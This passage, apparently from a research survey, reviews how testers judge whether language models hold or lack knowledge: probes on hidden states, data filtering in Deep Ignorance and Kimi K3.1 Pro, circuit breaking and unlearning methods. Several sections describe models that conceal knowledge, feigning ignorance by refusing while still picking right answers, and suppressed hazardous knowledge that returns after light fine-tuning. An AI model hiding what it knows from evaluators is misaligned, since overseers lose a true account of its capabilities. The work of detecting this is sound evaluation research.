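Unusual formats sometimes do worse than ordinary chat. Casademunt and colleagues also had the models continue the user's side of the conversation, which had worked well in earlier studies of models trained to keep secrets. Here it brought out fewer facts than ordinary chat (53.6% for Qwen3-32B and 18.4% for the smaller model). The smaller model usually stopped after a few words. Qwen3-32B often finished the user's message and then wrote the assistant's reply, which was still censored.

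## Can hidden states show knowledge that no answer shows?

A model may fail in every format that relies on its output and still have information about the fact in its hidden states. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are small classifiers that take the hidden states as input. If a probe can distinguish the right answer from wrong ones, the claim that the model lacks the fact is in doubt. But researchers train the probe, so its success may have little to do with what the model knows.

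### How a probe works

To probe a model for the site of the first Oasis gig, a tester gives it the question followed by a candidate answer, such as the Boardwalk. The tester then records the hidden state at one token, often the last, and at one layer (one of the stages of computation that the text passes through). A linear probe multiplies each number in this hidden state, h, by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

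score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until answers labelled correct get high scores and answers labelled wrong get low ones. The language model does not change. Testers often train a probe for every layer, keep the one that does best on a separate set of questions, and test it on new facts.

A probe only scores the answers it receives and cannot produce one itself, so a successful probe is closer to recognition than to recall.

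### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use such scores to define knowledge. For a question q, they pair every correct answer a with every plausible wrong answer ã and count how often the correct one scores higher:

K(q) = (number of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs)

S can be any score computed with information from the model. If a question has several wordings, K for the fact is the average across those wordings. A K of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

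External scores use only the probabilities a model gives to tokens, while internal scores may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score beats every external one:

average K (internal) > highest average K (any external score) + Δ

Here Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences.

One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The third column is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the fourth is the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked to judge it.

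| Answer | Correct? | Writes it | Judges it correct | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. In the third column, "Volvo" beats three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so the score is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but all its scores are below 0.5, so it would reject every answer if used as a yes-or-no classifier. A crude rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also get 8/8 here, so this example alone is weak evidence that the model knows who makes the bus.

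### A thousand attempts without the right answer

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on who married a person, wrote a book, made a product or released a musician's records. Gekhman and colleagues chose these kinds of question because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, drawing one greedy answer and 1,000 samples per question. Another model graded the answers. If the tested model had not produced the right answer, the researchers added it from their dataset.

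They trained the probe on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions, all of which the model could answer. If they had used right answers to easy questions and wrong answers to hard ones, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question, which would not help it choose between answers to the same question.

The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every type of fact. Its average K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score (14% higher for Llama and 57% for Gemma). The best external score was always the model's own judgement of the answer. Llama's gap is small because this score did especially well there. A tester with access to token probabilities can therefore find some of this knowledge without reading the model's hidden states.

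For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases could be luck, especially if the model kept repeating the same few wrong answers. A random ranking puts the right answer first 2% of the time when there are 49 wrong candidates, but 20% of the time when there are only four.

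Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. Someone with these models' weights and a good list of candidates could therefore get more correct answers from them than someone who only asks questions.

### Learning the task instead of reading the model

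A flexible enough probe can learn a task from its training examples even if the hidden states make the answer hard to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could do well only by memorising them.

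selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the 1,000-unit network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to the design of the control task. That task allows each word only one label, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal way to solve it is therefore pure memorisation, and it hardly resembles language.

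Researchers can also design a control for a cue they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. The probes could be relying on a state's position in the reasoning, so the study also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls.

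Testing a probe on facts that were not in its training data largely rules out memorised answers. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that appeared in both sets, and for marriages they also removed couples who appeared in one set with the husband and wife reversed. Their probe could not have memorised the answers, but it could have learned a cue that carries over to new questions. The right answers in its training data all matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. The probe may therefore have learned to prefer tidily written names, and the right answers that the researchers added by hand also used the dataset's wording. The researchers compared the probe only with scores based on the model's probabilities, so the size of this effect is unknown.

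### Difficulty, association and format

Hidden states also reflect how hard a question is, and a probe can use this to predict errors. After their experiments with first-letter hints, Xia and colleagues trained probes to predict which words a model would fail to produce. They evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

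| Predictor of failure | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.58–0.72 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Word frequency, length and two other simple features | 0.60–0.61 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Average failure of the other five models | 0.86–0.93 | 0.86–0.93 |

With shuffled labels the probe's AUC was about 0.51, so it was not just memorising. But the other models' failures predicted a model's errors much better than its own hidden states did, so the probe was probably detecting mostly how difficult a word is for any model. It is useful as a warning that an answer may be wrong, but it is poor evidence that a model has information about its own memory.

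Xia and colleagues also tried to separate failures on words the model could recognise from failures on words it could not. Only one of eight probes clearly beat chance, which could easily happen by luck. An earlier version of the analysis had looked better, with AUCs of up to 0.71, because it chose the best layer using the same data it reported results on. The English tests included at most 41 unrecognised words per model, so they could have missed a real signal.

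A signal that probes can read from hidden states may not affect what the model does. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found that probes could read a problem's difficulty from every layer, and that surface features of the problem explained about half of the variation in the probes' readings. When the researchers shifted one model's hidden states in the direction that the probe associated with difficulty, the readings in later layers changed, but the model did not reason for longer.

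Difficulty is less of a problem for Gekhman and colleagues, because K compares answers to the same question. But a false answer can still look right to a probe if the model strongly associates it with the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama and Chicago. Associating the two can help a model answer other questions about him, but it can also lead the model to say he was born there. To identify such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model answers. If blocking it changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as driven by association.

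In Llama 3 8B, probes could separate errors driven by association from correct answers with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for other errors. A high probe score may therefore mean that the model is recalling something about a subject such as Obama, whether or not it is true. A tester could mistake a strong false association for knowledge of the fact.

A probe for correctness can also succeed by detecting recent dates, if most of the questions a model gets wrong are about events after its training data ended. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, subject and length. The paper notes that studies usually leave out this comparison.

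Probes can also respond to layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (ICLR 2026), Devbunova examined probes that seem to show whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. Devbunova trained one on Llama 3.1 8B and then rewrote users' messages as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, but almost none when the rewriting only made the tone academic. It also missed every test item written as conversation.

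Training on both layouts in both groups lowered the error on rewritten messages to 7.2%, and the probe then identified all the conversational test items. But those items all came from one dataset, so the new probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. The result shows that the original probe's high accuracy was no evidence that the model can tell when it is taking a test, though it doesn't rule out that the model can.

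### Hidden knowledge or a misplaced threshold?

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output probabilities. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had a single change that made it false. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered yes every time.

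Before turning its output into probabilities, a model gives each token a raw score. The researchers subtracted the score for "NO" from the score for "YES". The model answers yes whenever this margin is above zero. If valid conclusions had a margin of about 5 and false ones about 3 (invented numbers), the model would always say yes, but moving the threshold from zero to 4 would separate them.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
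| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Correct answers with a new threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Fitting a new threshold on other logical structures recovered most of what the smallest model had seemed to lack. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect (81.4%), mainly because it moved the margins towards zero. The largest model did worse than the middle one because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". In the larger models, probes added little beyond the margin.

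The probe succeeded partly because some false conclusions sound odd even without the premises. A probe without access to the premises still reached 0.817. But when the false conclusion used the same words in swapped roles, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the ordinary probe reached 0.915. The smallest model had evidently compared the conclusion with the premises, but it answered yes regardless of the result.

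This is a good reason to check token probabilities before concluding that knowledge is hidden, but a misplaced threshold cannot explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*. K depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same when every score moves by the same amount. Gekhman and colleagues also included the model's judgement of each answer among their external scores. That judgement is essentially the same measure as the margin, and the probe still outperformed it. The tasks also differ, since Villuri and colleagues put the necessary information in the prompt, whereas the *Inside-Out* questions require facts stored in the parameters.

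Their tests of answers that models wrote themselves pose a more serious challenge. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted the correctness of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a probe picked a correct answer from four candidates for 34 of 39 questions, while a selector that saw only surface features did so for 35. In both studies, many wrong answers were visibly incomplete or unusable. The names of spouses and record labels contain fewer such clues, so the gap in *Inside-Out* is probably partly real, but its size is uncertain without a text-only baseline.

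### When a probe finds nothing

Villuri and colleagues also tested the smallest model on a task with no clues in the answer. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. The model again said yes every time. For paths of two or three moves, the probe reached an AUC of 0.704 and the margin 0.587, so the model had worked out part of the answer. For four to six moves, the AUCs were only 0.581 and 0.538, which the researchers classify as no detectable knowledge.

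A linear classifier found almost nothing, but this result covers only the layers and token positions tested, and only when the model answered without reasoning first. Letting the same model reason at length raised its accuracy on the logic task to 90.2%, well above what a new threshold achieved. Probing a model that answers without reasoning may therefore miss facts that reasoning helps it recall.

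A failed probe may also reflect the wording of the statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well probes could separate true from false statements after changes such as typos, unusual word order and translation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC for simple statements was at least 0.96 in the original wording and fell as the text became less like ordinary writing. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a mismatch between training and test text does not fully explain the drop. Statements that the model got right in a normal test were affected about as much as the rest. The model's own judgments of the statements were even more sensitive to these changes than the probes were.

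Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is fragile. Typos and odd word order might instead make a statement harder to read without changing the stored fact. That explanation fits translation less well, because the French and Spanish versions lowered the AUC sharply even though they were no more surprising to the model than the English ones. Either way, a tester who probes with a single wording can miss a fact that another wording would reveal.

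A probe's failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge if the same kind of probe, trained on the same amount of data, succeeds on comparable facts that the model clearly knows. A failure is also more convincing if the probe is more flexible, because it can find patterns that a linear one would miss. But as Hewitt and Liang's control task shows, a more flexible probe is better at learning the task by itself, which makes its successes harder to interpret.

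## Does filtering the training data leave a model ignorant?

When a developer removes a subject from the training data, researchers can expect the model not to know it even before testing, unless the filter missed some documents or the model can infer the facts from what is left. They can therefore use filtered models to see what results each test format gives when the knowledge should be missing.

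The best-controlled examples are the 6.9-billion-parameter base models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained for *Deep Ignorance*. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. For one model, the positive control, they used unfiltered text. For the others, they used the same text without the documents that a filter had flagged for hazardous biology. The rest of the training was the same for all the models.

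The filter uses a list of 6,178 terms, which a language model extracted from papers that the makers of WMDP labelled as close to hazardous knowledge. The strong filter drops every document with at least two of these terms. It removed about 8% of the web documents used for most of the training and 9% of the documents in a final stage with more science and exam-style questions. The weak filter treats the web text the same way, but in the final stage a small classifier puts back flagged documents that look harmless, so only 5% of that stage's documents are removed. In tests on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous papers. The filtered models scored within two points of the unfiltered one on MMLU, so they had lost little general knowledge.

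### Shortcuts in the biology questions

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. A person who knows no biology can score 46% on these questions by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers also gave three larger open models the options without the questions, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. Llama 3.3 70B, which scored highest, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out.

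All three models picked the right option for 405 of the questions. If their successes had been independent, this would have happened for only about 180 questions (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273), so the models were probably using many of the same cues. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions, leaving 868. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under letter scoring.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
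| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| The 405 removed | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| The 868 kept | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |

The removed questions tested knowledge as well as the use of cues. A filtered model can still notice which answer is longest, so it should do as well as the unfiltered model on questions that need nothing else. But the strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on the removed questions and by 8.5 points on the rest. One of the removed questions asks what an enzyme does when influenza viruses copy themselves. Only one option describes the enzyme correctly, so a model that knows some virology may pick it without seeing the question. Removing such questions makes the test harder to game, but it also discards some evidence of what knowledge the filter took away.

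### Two formats, two verdicts

Text scoring needs questions that make sense without a list of options. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to identify 197 questions that do not, such as those with the option "All of the above", and kept the other 1,076. In this format, the model is never given the options together, so it cannot use the differences between them as a cue.

These percentages of correct answers in both formats come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the unfiltered model's page published by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the study. They differ by up to 0.7 points from the scores above. The extra-weak filter removed only about 1% of the web documents and 2% of the documents in the final stage.

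| Model | Letter scoring, 868 questions | Text scoring, 1,076 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0 | 29.4 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 |

With letters, the unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance, the weak-filter model 9, and the strong-filter model 10.4. With text scoring, the unfiltered model scores 11.3 points above chance, the weak-filter model 1.8, and the strong-filter model slightly below chance. A tester who used only letters would report that the filter had removed about half of what the benchmark measures, while one who used only text scoring would report nearly all of it removed.

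The comparison is less exact because the two question sets differ. Since o3 excluded only 197 questions, at least 208 of the 405 shortcut questions are still in the text-scored set. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection of models and data includes both sets, so anyone could score the same questions both ways.

### Where the remaining points come from

Some shortcuts probably survived, because the researchers removed a question only if all three models got it right from the options alone. How well these models did on the remaining questions can be calculated from the published figures. Llama 3.3 answered about 696 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves 291 correct answers out of 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% and 26.8% for the other two models. The filtered models scored 34% to 35%, so cues in the options could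 explain anything from about a fifth of their margin over chance to most of it. With 6.9 billion parameters, the filtered models are probably worse at spotting such cues than the three larger models, but they also saw the questions. Giving the filtered models the options alone would test this more directly.

If shortcuts let a model without the knowledge score 33% instead of 25%, the two formats give nearly the same result. Under letter scoring, the unfiltered model is then 10 points above this baseline and the weak-filter model is 1 point above it, so the weak-filter model keeps about a tenth of the unfiltered model's margin.

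Another experiment suggests that the letter scores depend partly on test-taking skill. The researchers optimised changes to the models' hidden states to bring out right answers. The changes were surprisingly effective on the filtered models under letter scoring but not under text scoring, possibly because they brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

The filtered models may also infer some answers from ordinary biology, much of which the filters left in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of strong and weak filtering across the two stages of training, and all four models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% when answering with letters. Stricter filtering no longer lowered the score, which would be expected if the remaining points came from cues and ordinary biology, and few came from hazardous documents that the filters had missed. A model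 can give someone an answer by inferring it, even if it has not stored the fact. Anyone claiming that a model lacks certain knowledge should therefore test whether it can infer the facts as well as whether it has stored them.

In one experiment, researchers trained filtered models on hazardous-biology papers that another model had rewritten to contain false information. They expected this to lower the models' test scores, but it often raised them. False statements cannot teach the right answers, so the models may have become better at using cues in biology questions. However, one version of the papers kept the basic biology intact, and the models may have learned from that.

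The low text scores might also mean that text scoring is insensitive, since it detects little knowledge even in the unfiltered model. That model's text score of 36.3% corresponds to knowing 15% of the answers after correction for guessing, compared with 24% under letter scoring. Google's Gemma 3 4B scores 52.4% with letters, nine points more than the unfiltered model, but the two are level under text scoring. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct drops from 64.6% with letters to 46.3% with text.

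Low sensitivity alone would shrink every model's margin by the same proportion, so the filtered model would still have about half the unfiltered model's margin. Low sensitivity could explain the difference only if text scoring mainly missed facts that a model had learned weakly. This is possible, because a fact may appear once or twice in the filtered data, in a document that the filter missed, but many times in the unfiltered data.

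Sampling error is too small to explain the difference between the formats. With 1,076 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points. The weak-filter model's true text score could be as high as 29.4%, which would be nearly 40% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. The strong-filter model's could be as high as 27.0%, which would be just under a fifth of that margin. The text scores suggest that filtering removed most of the knowledge this format can detect, but they are too imprecise to show that none is left.

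### Filtering and circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the finished unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is further training that changes the model's hidden states for text on an unwanted subject but preserves them for other text. It is meant to scramble the model's processing of that subject.

The circuit-broken model scored 29.5% with letters and 29.1% with text, while the strong-filter model scored 35.4% and 24.4%. The circuit-broken model therefore seems to know less by the letter scores but more by the text scores. The weak-filter and circuit-broken models also swap order between the two formats, although their text scores are close enough for the difference to be chance. Another version combined circuit breaking with adversarial training, in which the researchers disturbed the hidden states to provoke unwanted answers and trained the model to resist.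 It scored 27.4% with letters and 24.4% with text, so it seems to know less than the strong-filter model by the letter scores and the same amount by the text scores.

After further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, both circuit-broken models soon began answering the hazardous-biology questions again, while the filtered models did not improve. The Wikipedia text was unrelated to the questions, so the circuit-broken models must have kept much of the knowledge. Circuit breaking had mainly lowered s, the chance of scoring on an answer the model knows, and left much of p, the share of answers it knows, intact. A tester who relied on letter scoring would have wrongly ranked the circuit-broken models as the most ignorant.

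### Practice, open books and further training

Filtering might also lower letter scores by removing practice with lettered options, if many of the flagged documents were exam questions. The researchers tested this by training the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the list of terms flagged. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weak-filter model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them stayed just under ten points, so a lack of practice does not explain it.

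The small gains are not surprising, because the final stage of training already included 28.6 million documents of instruction-following data, including multiple-choice questions. This check is useful for any filtered model, but it covers only letter scoring. A model could still have too little practice giving short factual answers to biology questions, which would lower its text score.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models could use hazardous biology provided in the prompt. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. The models received only the question and its options in the closed-book test, but in the open-book test they also received the abstract, which contained the answer. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, the filtered models scored close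 to chance on the closed-book test and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test.

The open-book result shows that the filtered models could understand the questions, follow the technical vocabulary and match an answer to its letter. Their closed-book failures are therefore more likely to reflect missing facts. The circuit-broken models did badly even when given the abstract, so their closed-book failures are no evidence that they lacked the facts. An open-book test can help a tester distinguish missing knowledge from a disturbance in how the model handles the subject.

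The closed-book result also supports the explanation that shortcuts raise the letter scores on WMDP-Bio. The new questions used letters too, but the researchers had told Claude not to make the right answer the longest, and the filtered models' scores fell to nearly chance. This evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers also asked for questions that would challenge experts, and these may have been too hard for a small model whatever its training data.

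For a model with a search tool, the open-book score matters more than the closed-book score. A filtered model may lack the facts in its parameters but still use them once it finds them online. Closed-book tests can therefore support a claim that the model itself lacks knowledge, but not the same claim about a product built around it.

The researchers then trained the models on the hazardous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed below the original unfiltered model, while the model with circuit breaking alone returned to the unfiltered level after only a little training. A gain does not prove that the knowledge was there before, because some of these papers were used to write the WMDP questions. But a model whose knowledge was only suppressed should recover quickly, so the slow improvement is further evidence that the filtered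 models had never learned much of it. EleutherAI describes the filtered models as resistant to this training but not robust, since enough good data would eventually teach them the subject.

All of these tests gave the models answers to choose from or to score. The models had no chat training, do not follow instructions and often repeat themselves, so asking them open questions in a chat would show little. Testers could still use raw completion, first-letter hints or probes. Each of these methods has revealed knowledge in other models that had failed a different test, and might do so here despite a near-chance text score. The models are also small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped scaling up training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. A larger filtered model might infer more from the ordinary biology in its training data.

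### Later filtering work

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering on models of very different sizes, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents suppressed medical ability just as much and harmed other abilities less. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, and the largest ones needed 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same medical ability. This makes it less likely that the results of *Deep Ignorance* hold only for small models.

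Rathi and Radford measured the probability that the models gave to medical text, and also used multiple-choice and free-answer questions. The probability of a text has no chance level, so it can reveal differences between models that would both score about 25% on a four-option test. But a model that learns medicine very inefficiently may still learn some of it, so the figure of 7,000 supports the claim that the model knows much less medicine, but not that it knows none. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* notes that Anthropic's own filtering study had results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*.

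The Chinese company Moonshot AI applied filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages of training but kept general programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It then tested whether the model could write working exploits for recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, with three attempts at each. A version trained without this filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%.

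Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still scored 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal therefore took away only about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

Several things could explain why this filter achieved less than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents, and the ability to write an exploit may depend less on such facts.

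Moonshot's test resembles an open-book exam because the model receives much of the information it needs in the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. A task counts as solved only if the model can make the program run code of its choice. The result shows a modest loss of ability, but not which facts about security the model has lost, if any. Asking both versions closed-book questions, such as those in the cybersecurity part of WMDP, would help separate a loss of facts from a loss of skill. Moonshot promised to publish the released model's weights by November 4, which would let outsiders ask it such questions, but they would also need the version trained without the filtering.

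Scoring a whole task as a success or failure also hides partial progress. NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated Kimi K3 with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test uses 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and it records how far a model gets, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to taking full control. Running both versions of K3.1 Pro on a graded test like this would show whether the removal made the model fail early or only at the last step.

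## Has a model forgotten what it was trained to unlearn?

Unlearning starts with a model that has learned the subject, whereas filtering aims to produce one that never did. The original model can therefore take the same test as a positive control. If it passes, the test can detect the knowledge. But the unlearned model may still fail because unlearning damaged its ability to answer, as circuit breaking did, rather than because it lost the knowledge.

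### Three ways to make a model forget

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, sort twelve unlearning methods into three families. The methods adjust the model's parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still behaves on the forget set as it did before unlearning, the retain loss is high if the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

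One family pushes the model's outputs away from those of the original. The best-known example is negative preference optimisation (NPO). If r is the probability the model now gives a forget-set text, divided by the probability the original model gave it, the forget loss can be written as

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting. The loss shrinks towards zero as r does, so training pushes hard on text the model still finds probable and eases off later. This term does not specify what the model should write instead, so the model may end up writing nonsense. NPO should therefore fool open questions, which require a readable answer, and text scoring, which depends on the probability of the answer's words.

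Another family scrambles the model's hidden states. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, uses the loss

‖h − c × u‖²

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer when the model reads forget-set text, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its size. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the subject comes up. RMU should lower scores in any format that mentions the subject, including letter scoring, and could also hide the knowledge from a probe on a later layer.

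The remaining family of methods trains the model to refuse, for example by making "I don't know" the most probable reply to questions about the subject. When asked chat questions, the model should then appear to have forgotten the subject even if it still knows it. The training should have less effect on text scoring, or on letter scoring when no option allows a refusal.

### Multiple choice against open answers

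Fan and colleagues used each of the twelve methods to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology. They asked it the WMDP biology questions as multiple choice and as open questions, with two worked examples to show the form of an open answer. A classifier judged whether each written answer implied the correct one. The table shows how often the written answers did.

| Family | Open answers judged correct |
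| --- | --- |
| Original model | 70% |
| Pushing outputs away | NPO 2%, GradDiff 3%, three others 0% |
| Scrambling hidden states | RMU 16%, RR 18%, RMU+LAT 21%, TAR 0% |
| Training refusals | IDK+AP 7%, DPO 24%, ELM 38% |

On multiple choice, NPO scored 28% and RMU 27%, so a tester would conclude that both had removed nearly all the knowledge. RMU's 16% on open answers suggests that it left some in place. Part of that score may come from guesses or ordinary biology knowledge, but the study did not include a fluent model without the hazardous knowledge for comparison, so the size of that part is unknown.

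NPO's 2% is weak evidence of forgetting, because the model had trouble writing anything. It answered one question by repeating a meaningless string. It also gave all four option letters similarly low scores, while the RMU model had mainly changed how they ranked. When Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B, the two methods had similar scores on MMLU (72% for NPO and 76% for RMU). But on school maths problems that require a written solution, the NPO model scored 0% and the RMU model 90%. On hazardous biology, 28% of the NPO model's open answers were still correct, compared with 34% for RMU.

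Models trained to refuse still picked many right answers on multiple-choice tests, more than models trained with the other unlearning methods. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Unlearners Can Lie* with IDK+AP, which trains models to say "I don't know" to some questions and answer others normally. The model refused many open-ended questions but kept much of its multiple-choice accuracy. The paper calls this masked knowledge.

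Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option does not solve the problem. Gu and colleagues found that models from the family that pushes outputs away often chose it. To check whether these models were responding to its meaning, the researchers replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. They also moved the extra option around at random, and the models chose it less often, at a rate closer to chance, so the models had apparently been choosing a position on the list.

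A fluent wrong answer also doesn't show whether a model has forgotten the right one. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. Some unlearning methods train a model on false information about a person, so it may answer "Berlin" when asked where Wattenbach was born. If the model still links him to Rantzau, it should favour Rantzau in a list of options, whereas a model that has lost the link should give every option about the same probability.

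Sun and colleagues propose a method that trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options of multiple-choice questions. The resulting model refused to answer 93% of open-ended questions about the people it was supposed to forget. Its even spread on multiple-choice questions is less informative, because the model was trained to produce it. Any test in the same format as the unlearning data has this weakness.

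### Forgetting a claim or forgetting a question

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether unlearning a fact with one set of questions carries over to other questions about it. They extracted claims from scientific papers and wrote up to eight questions about each, two in each of four formats. They divided the questions into two sets that covered the same claims in different words, used one set for unlearning, and tested the model on both.

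For computer science claims, they trained the open model OLMo 3 7B with gradient difference, which makes the forget set less probable and the retain set more probable. The model's accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89% to 88% on the others. The table gives the error rates after unlearning.

| Format | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims |
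| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 15% | 7% |
| True or false | 67% | 0% |
| Fill in the blank | 39% | 17% |
| Assertion and reason | 51% | 18% |

Multiple-choice questions alone would show little forgetting, while true-or-false questions would suggest a lot. Paul and colleagues interpret the high error rate on true-or-false questions as stronger forgetting. But a model that had forgotten the claims and was guessing would get about half the questions wrong, and this model got 68 of 101 wrong, clearly more than half. In their published example, one of the two true-or-false statements is true and the other is false. If most pairs follow this pattern, the model may have learned to avoid answering "true", which would also explain why it made no errors on the other set.

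Unlearning did carry over to other questions in some cases. A version of NPO, applied to Llama 3 8B with medical claims, lowered accuracy from 72% to 27% on the questions used for unlearning and from 56% to 15% on the others. But the model's MMLU score also dropped from 65% to 47%, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been general damage to the model.

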